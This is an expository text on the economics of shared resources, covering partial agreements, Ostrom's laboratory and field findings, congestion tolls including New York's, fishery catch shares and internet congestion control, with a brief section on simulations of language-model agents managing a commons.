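In the commons game, users outside an agreement take more when its members cut back. Three users who act separately each take 1/4 and earn 1/16. Suppose two of them agree to choose their use jointly and share their earnings. They then behave like one user facing one rival, so the pair takes 1/3 and the outsider takes 1/3. The return on each unit is 1/3, and each side earns 1/9. The outsider keeps the full 1/9, while each member of the pair gets 1/18, which is less than the 1/16 each earned without the agreement.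 The pair cut its use by 1/6, and the outsider offset half of that cut by taking 1/12 more.

Economists know this result from Cournot competition, where firms play the same game. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that firms that merge can earn less together than they did apart. With linear demand, a merger can be profitable only if the merging firms have at least 80 percent of the market, as *Horizontal mergers and successive oligopoly* (Ziss, 2004) recounts. The same limit applies to the commons game. With five users, four just break even by restraining themselves together, and with ten users, at least nine must do so to avoid a loss.

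Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, let the group move first. It publicly commits to a total use G, and the outsiders then choose their best responses. If the group has m of the N members, each unit then returns (1 − G)/(N − m + 1). The group earns G times that, which is highest when G is 1/2, whatever the group's size.

With three users, a pair that moves first therefore takes 1/2, or 1/4 each, and the outsider responds with 1/4. They take the same amounts without an agreement, and everyone earns 1/16. The pair no longer loses by agreeing, but it doesn't restrain itself either. Moving first matters for an agreement among all three, which gives each of them 1/12. If members and outsiders choose at the same time, a user who leaves earns 1/9, so the agreement falls apart. If the remaining pair can move first, leaving earns a user only 1/16,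 so all three prefer to stay.

Larger groups gain much less. The table shows the results for eight users when the group moves first.

| Members of the group | Earned by each member | Earned by each outsider | Total use (optimum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | – | 0.0123 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.0179 | 0.0051 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.0156 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.0139 | 0.0278 | 0.83 |
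| 8 | 0.0313 | – | 0.50 |

A group of two uses its first move to take more than before, and total use rises. A group of five is stable in Gilles and colleagues' sense, because a member who left would see their payoff fall from 0.0125 to 0.0100, and an outsider who joined would see theirs fall from 0.0156 to 0.0139. A group of six is not stable, because any member would do better by leaving the other five.

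Partial cooperation improves welfare only slightly in Gilles and colleagues' example, although they conclude that the improvement is significant. The stable group of five raises the total surplus from 40 to 44 percent of the optimum, and most of that gain goes to the three outsiders. Each member earns about 1 percent more than with no agreement. With a hundred users, a group of 51 is stable, and the surplus stays at about 4 percent of the optimum.

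Moving first also requires the group to commit to its total. Once the three outsiders have responded to the group of five by taking 1/8 each, the group would earn more by cutting its total from 1/2 to 5/16. If the outsiders foresee this, they will take more from the start, and the group will lose the advantage of moving first.

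## Agreements, monitoring and punishment among the users

Herders can punish one of their number by ruining the pasture, but this hurts everyone. If they know one another, they can also agree on a limit, watch who breaks it, and fine him or shout at him. Game theory predicts that none of this will help if the players care only about money and know when the game will end. Players lose nothing by breaking a promise to hold back, so a sensible listener ignores it. Imposing a fine costs money, so no one does it in the last round, when there is no later behaviour to influence. By the previous section's reasoning back from the last round, the threat of a fine is then empty in every earlier round too.

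### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this prediction in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, a title that alludes to Thomas Hobbes's line in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are but words. Their experiments used the Indiana game, in which eight players together earn the most when they put a total of 36 tokens in the shared pool, but self-interest leads them to put in 64.

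Ostrom summarizes the results together with those of the team's related experiments. Players with 10 tokens earned 66 cents a round in equilibrium and could earn 91 cents at the optimum. Players with 25 tokens earned 70 cents and could earn 83, because the experimenters paid them only half of what the computer showed.

In the sessions with repeated talk, players first completed ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they met face to face to discuss what to do. They then chose in private and learned only the group's total. In the sessions with fines, players could see what each person had put in and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. In a last set of sessions, players who already knew the game met once to decide whether to have fines, how large they should be, and how much each person should put in.

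| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum rent | Share after fees and fines | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | no fines | – |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | no fines | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% | no fines | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | no fines | 13% |
| Fine without talking | 25 | 39% | gain wiped out | – |
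| Talk once, then use the experimenters' fines | 25 | 85% | 69% | – |
| Talk once and adopt their own limit and fines | 25 | 93% | – | 4% |
| Talk once without adopting such an agreement | 25 | 56% | – | 42% |

Talk had a large effect even though nobody could enforce a promise. When total investment was too high, the players scolded the defector without knowing who it was. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and remarks like this often got the defector to keep the agreement again. When players could talk only once and had no fines, the improvement soon faded. The two groups in the last row, which were nearly in that situation, broke their agreements ten times as often as the groups that had chosen fines.

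When players could not talk, fines were mostly a waste. The predicted number of fines was zero, but players paid for many. They fined more when fining was cheap and when each cent spent took more from the target. Most fines went to heavy users, but a few players who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on the lightest users, whom they suspected of having fined them. In a 2010 experiment with a different resource, Marco Janssen and colleagues also found that costly punishment raised net earnings only when players could talk.

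The 93 percent figure is the least certain of these. It comes from four groups of experienced players who had chosen to adopt fines, and the two groups that didn't may have been less cooperative from the start, so it doesn't show how much a group gains from choosing its own fines. The advantage of combining talk with fines is clearer, since the groups that reached 85 percent had no choice about the fines.

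### More to take, and people outside the agreement

When players could talk, those with 10 tokens earned almost all the available rent, while those with 25 tokens earned less than two-thirds of it, or 73 percent according to a later comparison reproduced in Ostrom (2005). The players with 25 tokens had more to gain by defecting. At the optimum each player puts in 4.5 tokens on average and earns a rent of 40.5 cents, compared with 16 cents in equilibrium, so cooperation adds 24.5 cents a round. A lone defector with 10 tokens can put them all in and add 36 cents to his rent, which is 1.5 times the gain from cooperation. With 25 tokens he does best to put in 20, which adds 62 cents, or 2.5 times the gain from cooperation. Halving the cash payments did not change this ratio.

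A defector with 25 tokens also does more damage than one with 10, reducing each of the others' rent by 43 percent instead of 15 percent. The others see only the total, so they can mistake one person's cheating for a general breakdown of the agreement.

An agreement is even harder to keep when some users are not part of it. Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000), whose results Ostrom recounts, let six of the eight players talk and kept the other two out of the discussion. In some sessions these two could put in as many tokens as they liked, while in others they had to put in 4 to 12, or a computer drew a number in that range for them.

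| Who the two outsiders were | Tokens per insider after talk | Tokens per outsider | Share of the maximum rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 4 to 12 tokens | 5.95 | 8.13 | 68.5% |
| People, 4 to 12 tokens | 5.61 | 8.28 | 80.4% |
| People, no limit | 9.00 | 9.90 | 6.1% |

When outsiders were unrestricted, most of the damage came from the insiders. The six insiders put in about 20 more tokens than when outsiders were restricted, while the outsiders together put in about 3 more. The insiders reached an agreement in less than a third of the rounds and broke it half the time. Ostrom's explanation is that the insiders could always blame the outsiders for a high total.

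They also had a reason not to bother with an agreement. Suppose the six act as one user and the outsiders respond in their own interest. The six then put in 18 tokens between them, each outsider also puts in 18, and each insider earns a rent of 13.5 cents, less than the 16 cents he gets without an agreement. If the outsiders can put in no more than 12 tokens, the six do best with 24 between them and each earns 24 cents, so the limit made the agreement worth keeping. There were only five sessions with computerized outsiders and three of each of the other kinds, but the gap is wide and consistent with these calculations.

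Inequality among the members was a smaller obstacle. Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) gave four players 24 tokens each and four players 8, so any limit on use raised the question of who should cut back the most. When these groups could talk, they still came close to the results of groups with equal endowments.

Other kinds of players respond to talk as well. Cardenas had Colombian villagers who lived off local forests choose how many months a year to gather wood in a game. A player in a group that made the best choices could earn about 12,900 pesos in a session, at a time when a day's wage was about 7,000. By the end, the villagers earned 57.7 percent of the maximum without talk and 76.1 percent with it. These are shares of total earnings, so they aren't comparable with the shares of rent from Indiana. Groups whose members already shared a resource such as a mangrove made better use of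 the discussions, and differences in wealth made talk less effective.

### Why people keep promises and pay to punish

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list several reasons why talk might help. It could make strangers feel like a group, teach them how the game works, show them who is likely to cooperate, or lead them to commit themselves and create norms.

Talk helps partly by teaching, since the Indiana players used their first discussions to work out the best total. But teaching can't be the main reason, because talk also raised cooperation from 31 to 72 percent in the one-round experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, where the payoffs were simple.

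Another account assumes that players are self-interested and treats talk as a way for them to settle on a good equilibrium of a repeated game. The Indiana players knew only that the session would last at most two hours. This limited the number of rounds, but few people reason backwards from a last round they can't identify. With the payoffs above, the threat of permanent overuse would deter a defector if he thought the chance of another round was at least 0.59 with 10 tokens, or 0.72 with 25. For most of the session the chance was higher than that. A self-interested player can also gain by fining a defector. A defector with 25 tokens costs each of the others 17 cents a round, so a player who stops him for a fee of 5 cents recovers the fee in one round, although he would rather someone else paid it.

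This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that cooperation would disappear in games with a single round, and the Dawes experiment contradicts that. It also predicts that cooperation would collapse in any round that players know is the last, which is partly true. In a 1997 experiment by Dickhaut and colleagues, which Ostrom describes, one player could send up to $10 to another. The experimenters tripled the money, and the second player decided how much to return. Each pair knew they would play exactly twice. In the first round, 20 of the 23 second players returned more than their partner had sent. Nineteen of those 20 partners sent money again, but only seven got back more than they sent. Much of the honesty in the first round was therefore aimed at getting money in the second. The Indiana players also never used the grim trigger, though much of the theory of repeated games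 relies on it. They complained or imposed fines, and then went on cooperating.

A third account is conditional cooperation, people's willingness to limit their use as long as enough others do. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 people how much they would pay into a common fund for each possible average payment by the others. About half paid more when the others paid more, and about 30 percent were free riders, who paid nothing whatever the others did. This explains why cooperation without talk tends to decay, because conditional cooperators cut back when they see others free riding, and why talk and fines work well together, since talk reassures the conditional cooperators and fines restrain the free riders.

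It doesn't fully explain the Indiana sessions. If three in ten people always free ride, only about one in seventeen groups of eight would have no free riders, yet the groups with 10 tokens kept 95 percent of their promises. Some people who would free ride in a single anonymous round must have cooperated, either because they expected to gain from later rounds or because they had promised to.

Christoph Vanberg's 2008 experiment separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the other side's expectations. After pairs of players had exchanged messages, he switched some of them to new partners who had received promises from somebody else and didn't know about the switch. The new partners expected just as much, but players kept another person's promise less often than their own. Making a promise therefore affects behaviour beyond the effect of the other side's expectations.

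Games in which the punisher can't profit later provide evidence of a taste for punishing. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter had groups of four pay into a common fund and reshuffled them so that nobody met the same person twice. More than 80 percent of the players paid at least once to punish someone, usually a person who had contributed less than average, and contributions rose. *Sanctioning by Participants in Collective Action Problems*, an early paper from the Indiana team, had already concluded that standard equilibrium theory doesn't explain the fines people impose in the lab or the field. But a taste for punishing doesn't always help the group. *The Perils of Peer Punishment* (De Melo and Piaggio, 2012) studied Uruguayan fishers who could express disapproval of one another but couldn't take one another's money. Some fishers punished people who had held back, and those people then took more.

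Punishment seems to work best when users share norms about what it is for. People can resent a fine that they would consider just if their group had chosen the rule. In *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources*, Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006) compared talk, outside regulation and both together in three fishing regions of Colombia. They found that combining the two did better than either alone only in some regions and under some rules.

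### Rules that villages made for themselves

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examines why some groups of users had kept a shared resource going for generations. The main arrangements it covers ranged from over a hundred to over a thousand years old. Their detailed rules had little in common, but Ostrom found eight "design principles" that most of them shared. The table restates these principles and adds what each one changes in the games described so far.

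| Design principle | What it changes in the game |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and where it ends | Newcomers can't take what the members leave |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | The agreed use is one the resource can bear and the members will accept |
| Users can help to change the rules | Conditional cooperators have reason to expect others to comply |
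| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Others notice a defection sooner, so less patience is enough |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | A mistake doesn't end the agreement |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Users can tell a mistake from cheating |
| The government accepts the users' right to organize | Offenders can't escape by appealing to outsiders |
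| Larger systems consist of smaller units | Most cooperation takes place in groups small enough to sustain it |

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule tied each family's use to its own hay, which the neighbours could easily check. The official who imposed the fines kept half the money. Japanese mountain villages sent out patrols to guard their common land, and the guards could demand cash and sake from people they caught. Farmers around Valencia, in Spain, have brought disputes over irrigation water to their own court, which meets in public every week.

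Paying the guard out of the fines removes much of the problem of who will bear the cost of punishment. Villages in the Italian Alps did this for centuries under contracts called *Carte di Regola*, which gave a share of the fine to whoever reported an offence. Suppose inspecting a neighbour costs 10 cents and earns the inspector 5 cents for every token above the limit. Inspection is then profitable, even for someone with no taste for punishing, once the neighbour is more than two tokens over, and a neighbour who knows this will stay within two. Casari and Plott (2003) tried such a system in the laboratory with the Indiana payoffs, and it raised earnings well above the 28 percent of the optimum that players reached without it.

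Some rules work without guards because the users monitor each other. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, began to draw lots each September for a list of named fishing spots. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day after that, so all of them had the same chances at the best spots. A boat that went to a spot out of turn would find another crew already there, with good reason to object. This rotation is an example of the turn-taking equilibrium described in the previous section.

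Ostrom also described failures, including the Sri Lankan beach-net village, which kept its rotation but lost the rent to newcomers. Fishers at Bodrum, another Turkish port, failed to agree on limits as larger boats and newcomers crowded in. Groundwater users in parts of southern California kept pumping more than the rain replaced. None of the clear failures in the book had more than three of the eight features.

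A government can also destroy a working arrangement. According to Ostrom, many developing countries nationalized forests and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, and the governments lacked the money and staff to guard the resources, which in practice became open to all.

### Did the rules cause the survival?

Ostrom chose the cases in *Governing the Commons* largely because they had lasted, so the features they share may not be what made them last. If nine villages in ten appoint guards, and guards make no difference, then nine in ten of the surviving commons will have guards, and someone who looks only at survivors could wrongly conclude that guards caused the success. The failures in the book help to answer this criticism, but there are only a few, and Ostrom judged both the outcomes and whether the features were present. The political scientist Arun Agrawal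 added in 2001 that researchers had proposed more than 30 conditions for success, far more than a handful of case studies can test.

Larger comparisons have mostly supported the principles. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 relevant studies, found good support overall, and suggested splitting three of the eight principles into two parts each. In 2005 Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom compared 178 groups of forest users and found that regular monitoring was associated with better forest condition, whether or not the groups were close-knit or formally organized. According to Ostrom, Lam compared over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that systems farmers had built from mud, stone and timber gave higher yields than modern concrete ones run by government agencies.

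All of these compare groups that differ in other ways. People may guard a forest more carefully because it is worth guarding, and farmers may have organized themselves where the water was easiest to manage. An experiment can rule out these explanations by deciding at random which groups get a rule. Tara Slough and colleagues published one on community monitoring in 2021. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities in six countries and compared these with 347 others. Most of the 400 took it up for the year of the trial. Use of the shared resources fell and users were more satisfied, but both effects were modest.

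That result makes it hard to claim that selection explains the whole association between monitoring and success. It also suggests that one principle, introduced alone and from outside, does far less than the old commons might lead one to expect. But the trial lasted only a year and tested only one of the eight features. Nobody has run a comparable test of all eight, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since researchers can't assign rules that users have to make for themselves.

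### Language models that write their own laws

Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the GovSim simulation to test whether groups of language models could sustain a shared resource when they were able to talk. Most groups exhausted it. Only the most powerful models of the time ever sustained it, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Talk was essential to the successes. Most failures occurred because models didn't predict how their own use would later affect the group, and adding a prompt about what would happen if everybody did the same helped. This suggests that the failures were due more to poor planning than to the game's incentives. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, confirmed that larger models did better in the simulation. In later studies cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, stronger reasoning did not reliably produce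 cooperation.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies five copies of a model that share a lake for up to 12 rounds and can pass laws. Each copy needs seven fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After fishing, the models discuss what to do, and any of them can propose a law in the form of a short computer program. Software tests the proposal on a copy of the lake and shows the voters its effects. A law that wins a majority stays in force. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member.

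When fish are abundant, a full lake can yield 50 a round and the five users need 35. Lawmaking raised the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 percent, across eight models with five runs each. The groups without laws could already talk, so the gain came from binding rules. The evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

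Lawmaking made almost no difference when the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 fish a round. That was enough for four models but not five, so cutting back equally could not keep everyone alive. With laws, one run in 40 ended without a starvation, and without laws none did. The models often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted against it. Groups that started with a common reserve of 100 fish survived in 27.5 percent of runs, mostly by dividing the reserve among their members.

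The votes also depended on what the ballot showed. When Rehm repeatedly had the models vote on the same law, it passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent of the time if the expulsion would come only in a later crisis.

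## Tolls, quotas and allocation rules

Villagers who know one another can agree on a limit and scold whoever breaks it, but drivers in a large city and the millions of people who share the Internet's links can't. A government or network operator can instead change the game for everyone by charging for use, capping it, or deciding who bears the delay when the resource is full.

### A charge equal to the external cost

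Pigou's remedy was to charge each user the external cost of his use. In his two-road example, the optimum puts 500 drivers on the narrow road. One more driver there would slow each of them by 0.001 minutes, an external cost of half a minute. Suppose the city sets a toll that drivers dislike as much as half a minute of driving. With fewer than 500 cars on the narrow road, time and toll together come to less than the wide road's 1 minute, so more drivers join. With more than 500, some leave. Self-interested drivers therefore split evenly between the two roads.

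The toll alone makes no driver better off, however. Drivers on the narrow road spend half a minute driving and pay a toll worth another half, while those on the wide road still need the full minute that everyone needed before. The toll revenue is worth exactly the 250 minutes of driving saved, so drivers gain only if they get it back. If the city divides it equally among all drivers, each bears a net cost equivalent to 0.75 minutes. The share must not depend on which road a driver took, because refunding the toll to those who paid it would bring everyone back to the narrow road.

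A toll can leave every driver worse off unless the revenue is returned to them. If the wide road takes 1.5 minutes, all 1,000 drivers use the narrow one and need 1 minute each. The optimal toll on the narrow road is then worth 0.75 minutes, which moves 250 drivers to the wide road. Each driver's travel time and toll now total 1.5 minutes, half a minute more than before. Returning the revenue in equal shares reduces this total to 0.94 minutes.

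The same reasoning gives the tax for the commons game x_i(1 − X). The external cost there, X − x_i, is 1/2 − 1/(2N) at the optimum, so the tax per unit is

t = (N − 1)/(2N)

With the tax, a user earns x_i(1 − t − X). This is the original game with 1 − t in place of 1, so each user takes (1 − t)/(N + 1), which equals the optimal amount, 1/(2N). For ten users the tax is 0.45. After paying it, each user earns 0.0025, less than a third of the 0.0083 they earned when everyone overused the resource. If the revenue is split equally among the ten, each ends up with 0.025, about three times as much as before the tax.

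### New York's charge

Since 5 January 2025, drivers have had to pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street by car in the daytime and $2.25 at night. This toll is cruder than Pigou's, because someone who drives around the zone all day pays the same as someone who parks after two streets. According to *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), the board of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's public transport, had approved a $15 toll, but the plan was paused in 2024 and then went ahead at the lower price.

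Researchers used Google Maps data to compare speeds in New York's congestion charging zone with those in a weighted mix of other large American cities, to account for nationwide changes in traffic. They estimate that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and 10 percent after that, which is consistent with some drivers returning once they learned that the roads were faster. Returning drivers can use up the whole gain from widening a free road, but in New York they have to pay, so part of the gain lasts.

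Other measures differ. The MTA press release *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 percent, and that weekday speeds there rose by 4 percent. The comparison is with 2024, not with what would have happened in 2025 without the charge. Bus speeds in the zone had been falling in the two years before, so the smaller figure does not contradict the larger one.

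SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds no rebound in the number of vehicles. Weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier. Yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, its lowest on record. Entries by private cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while entries by taxis and hired cars, whose passengers pay only $0.75 or $1.50 a trip, rose by 2 percent and now make up more than a third of the total. Entry counts also don't measure how long each vehicle stays in the toll zone, and a charge for entering may do little about cars that circulate there all day.

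Cook and colleagues found that traffic sped up on the free roads around the zone, which opponents had warned would become more crowded. Drivers made fewer trips into the zone, so there were fewer cars on the roads leading to it. Speeds rose by 6.4 percent on the outside roads where at least 80 percent of drivers had been heading to or from the zone, and by 1 to 1.5 percent on the highways and main roads that few such drivers used.

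| Trips by private car | Do drivers pay to make the trip? | Rise in average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Into the zone | Yes | 3.7% |
| Within the zone | No | 4% |
| Out of the zone | No | 6.2% |
| Entirely outside it | No | 0.4–1.9% |

Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) studied ambulance response times in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* and also found little sign that congestion had moved to neighboring areas. The main contrary evidence comes from Prajapati (2026), who estimates in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* that traffic fell by 42 percent on streets in the zone and rose by 25 percent on the East River bridges. The first figure is nearly four times the official fall in entries. The second comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, and Prajapati notes that the charge applies to the bridges from Brooklyn into the zone, so drivers would have little reason to use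 them to avoid it. The MTA also reports faster morning traffic on all four of the bridges he seems to mean, which is hard to reconcile with a 25 percent rise in traffic.

Most drivers who pay the toll are worse off, as on Pigou's roads. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, an earlier version of the study, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) calculated that a driver bound for the zone gains only if an hour of their time is worth more than $153. But drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week, excluding toll revenue, if their time is worth $40 an hour. Unlike in the two-road example, drivers who paid nothing also gained.

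Draft slides by the same team, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimate the daily effects on private cars. The 274,000 trips into the zone saved 12,780 hours but cost drivers about $7.90 a trip, for a net loss of $1.7 million. Another 27.3 million untolled trips saved 89,930 hours, worth $3.6 million, or about 12 seconds and 13 cents a trip. Drivers therefore gained overall only if savings that hardly anyone would notice are counted. If tiny savings are worth less per minute than large ones, the gain shrinks, and the case for the toll depends more on its revenue, which was over $550 million in the first year after costs. The MTA uses this revenue to finance public transport, so people who don't drive get much of the gain.

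The charge has survived politically so far. A federal judge ruled the Trump administration's attempt to end it unlawful. In November 2026, the same administration offered other large cities $100 million in grants for traffic schemes that may include such charges (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

### Earlier schemes, and trials with small gains

Singapore, London, Stockholm, Milan and Gothenburg charged drivers before New York did. According to *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026), well-enforced schemes have cut the number of vehicles entering the charged area by 10 to 30 percent. The evidence on surrounding roads is mixed. Cook and colleagues cite one study that found less traffic on the untolled roads leading into central London, and another that found more on some untolled roads in Milan.

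Less traffic doesn't prove a large net gain, since people who stop driving lose something too. Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, tried to measure the net gain in Bangalore, one of the most congested cities in the world. The study followed 497 commuters with a phone app and charged some of them through a prepaid account. One charge varied with departure time. In response, commuters who would have left before the morning peak left 3 to 4 minutes earlier. The other charge, a flat fee for passing through an area on the commuter's usual route, made people 27 percentage points more likely to take a longer free detour.

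From these responses he estimated that commuters would pay about 595 rupees ($9.20) to save an hour of travel, and how much they disliked arriving early or late. He used 140,000 recorded trips to estimate how much each extra car slows the rest, then simulated the best possible charges, which cut the average trip from 37.5 to 35 minutes. After allowing for the less convenient departure times, and with all the revenue returned, commuters gained 8.9 rupees each, which is worth less than a minute of their time.

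A 7-kilometre trip at the peak in Bangalore added about 15 minutes to the city's total driving time. But delay there rises linearly with traffic, and commuters are willing to shift their trips only a little. A driver who leaves 15 minutes earlier slows others almost as much as before, so the shift does little to reduce total delay.

When Kreindler assumed that delay rises more steeply, with traffic to the power of 1.5, the gain was almost five times as large. Cook and colleagues attribute New York's results to similarly steep curves, on which removing a few cars lets the rest go much faster. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a city can't use either to predict its own gain without measuring how traffic affects delay on its roads. Kreindler also let simulated commuters cancel trips or switch to public transport, and the gain stayed low under reasonable assumptions. He did not model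 moves to a new home or job.

Other trials charged for more than congestion. In *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice*, Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues (2026) gave Swiss travellers a budget for eight weeks and deducted the estimated cost of their trips to others, including pollution and accidents. Those costs fell, mainly because people drove less and used other means of transport. In the large randomised trial reported in *Road Pricing*, by Ciccone, Garnache and Andreassen, charges reduced the costs drivers impose on others by 5.3 percent, but drivers of electric cars responded much less. Trials of a few weeks or months probably understate the effect of permanent charges, because few people buy a different car or change jobs for a temporary payment.

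### Catch shares and the race to fish

A government can also limit use directly. In a fishery, the simplest way is to cap the total catch and close the season when the fleet reaches the cap. This can protect the fish, but it doesn't preserve the rent. Each skipper tries to catch as much as he can before the season closes, so he buys a bigger boat and goes out in bad weather. As the fleet catches fish faster, the season gets shorter. In British Columbia's halibut fishery, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990.

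Catch shares divide the cap among the skippers in advance. A skipper who owns 2 percent of the catch gets no more by fishing faster, so he can fish when it is cheapest and prices are good. British Columbia introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1991, and the season soon lasted about eight months.

If skippers can sell their quotas, the catch also moves to whoever can land it most cheaply. In the regrowing fishery, two skippers had costs of 3 and 5 a day, and without rules the first drove the second out and earned 100. Suppose the government keeps the stock at its best level of 0.65 with a cap of 35 days' catch, and gives each skipper half. A day brings in 6.5, so the first earns 3.5 a day and the second 1.5. If the second sells all his quota to the first for 2.5 per day's catch, he earns 43.75 without fishing, and the first earns 78.75 after paying him. Together they make 122.5, as much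 as a sole owner with the lower costs would.

The first skipper is still worse off than before, when he earned 100. He would need about three-quarters of the quota to do as well, which would leave the second with about 22. Trade makes total earnings as large as possible however the government divides the quota, but the division determines each skipper's share, so skippers fight over it. Catch shares also don't give anyone ownership of the fish in the sea, so a skipper can still gain by throwing back small fish and filling his quota with larger ones. The stock survives only if the government sets a sensible cap and enforces it.

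In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham published the largest comparison, covering over 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. Fisheries with tradable catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed, meaning their catch had fallen below a tenth of its record. However, only 121 fisheries had catch shares, and governments may have introduced them where fisheries were already well run. There is stronger evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. In 2017 Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith matched 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that seasons grew longer after adoption.

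Timothy Essington's 2010 study of North American fisheries found that catch shares made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year but changed their average levels little. This is to be expected if the cap protects the stock and the shares protect the rent. Both the cap and the shares probably contributed to Costello and colleagues' result, because a skipper with a permanent share of the catch has a reason to support a lower cap.

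### Fees and quotas in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of different rules, which is hard to do with fishery data. In *Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons*, Ambec, Garapin and colleagues (2009) had 128 students in Grenoble play a commons game in groups of eight under four sets of rules, for seven rounds each. Every player divided 4 units between a safe investment and a shared pool, which paid 230 − 3X a unit, where X was the total number of units in the pool. The safe investment paid 90 a unit to half the players and 120 to the rest, so the players who got 90 were the ones who ought to use the pool.

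Under free access, putting all 4 units in the pool was a dominant strategy for each player, which would bring the group's total to 32. Three rules each aimed to halve that total. Fixed quotas let each player put in 2 units. Tradable quotas let players buy and sell these rights at a price of 77, set by the experimenters. The fee charged 154 to anyone who used the pool and paid 154 to anyone who stayed out, much as a city might charge drivers on one road and pay those on the other. In theory, every player would do better under any of the three rules than under free access.

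| Rule | Average use of the pool | Average profit per round | Players who earned more than under free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 28.6 | 557.5 | – |
| Fee and subsidy | 15.3 | 583.7 | 68% |
| Tradable quotas | 15.2 | 583.4 | 72% |
| Fixed quotas | 14.9 | 568.4 | 55% |

Use fell by almost half under every rule, but between 28 and 45 percent of the players earned less than under free access. Most of them had poor outside options. In individual rounds, players with poor outside options earned more than under free access only about half the time under the fee and tradable quotas, and a third of the time under fixed quotas.

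One reason is that they had earned more under free access than the theory assumed. Players put in 28.6 units instead of 32, so each unit earned about 144, and a player who put in all 4 earned about 577. Under the fee or the tradable quotas, such a player could earn at most 574. Rules designed to improve on completely selfish behavior can therefore hurt people who were benefiting from others' partial restraint.

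Average earnings were the same under the fee and the tradable quotas. Under the fee, the players who ought to use the pool accounted for 84 percent of its use, compared with 75 percent under the quotas. But a player who misjudged the fee gave up 308, including the lost subsidy, whereas each quota cost only 77. Total use also exceeded the target in 28 percent of the fee rounds, which the quotas made impossible, so a regulator who fears a collapse might prefer quotas. These results assume perfect enforcement, and the fixed price meant that players did not have to find one themselves.

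### Making greedy senders wait

Some rules involve neither payments nor quotas. On the Internet, computers send data in packets, which wait in a queue when a link is busy and are dropped if the queue is full. In October 1986, congestion cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson's remedy, published in 1988, was a rule that each sender raises its rate gradually and halves it when a packet goes missing.

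Nothing forces a sender to halve its rate after losing a packet. Suppose two senders share a link, raise their rates at the same speed, and both lose a packet whenever the link is full. One then cuts its rate by half and the other by only a tenth. Between losses, each regains what it gave up, and both regain the same amount, so half of the first sender's peak rate equals a tenth of the second's. The second therefore gets five times as much as the first, or 83 percent of the full link. If the first also cuts by only a tenth, they share the link equally again, but lose packets five times as often as when both halved their rates.

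In 2002 Aditya Akella and colleagues asked what would happen if every sender chose its transmission rule selfishly. With the software of the early Internet, the equilibrium was reasonably efficient because senders that transmitted too fast were slow to recover from lost packets. With newer software, which recovers quickly, the equilibrium was very inefficient.

Many senders now use a rule called CUBIC, which cuts the sending rate by less than half after a loss. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which estimates the capacity of the link and largely ignores occasional losses. Ranysha Ware and colleagues showed in 2019 why one BBR sender could take 40 percent of a link that it shared with as many as 16 senders using older rules. In 2022 Ayush Mishra, Wei Han Tiu and Ben Leong found that this advantage shrinks as more senders adopt BBR. At some mixture of BBR and CUBIC, nobody gains speed by switching.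 The choice of rule is then a game of Chicken, not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for senders who care only about speed.

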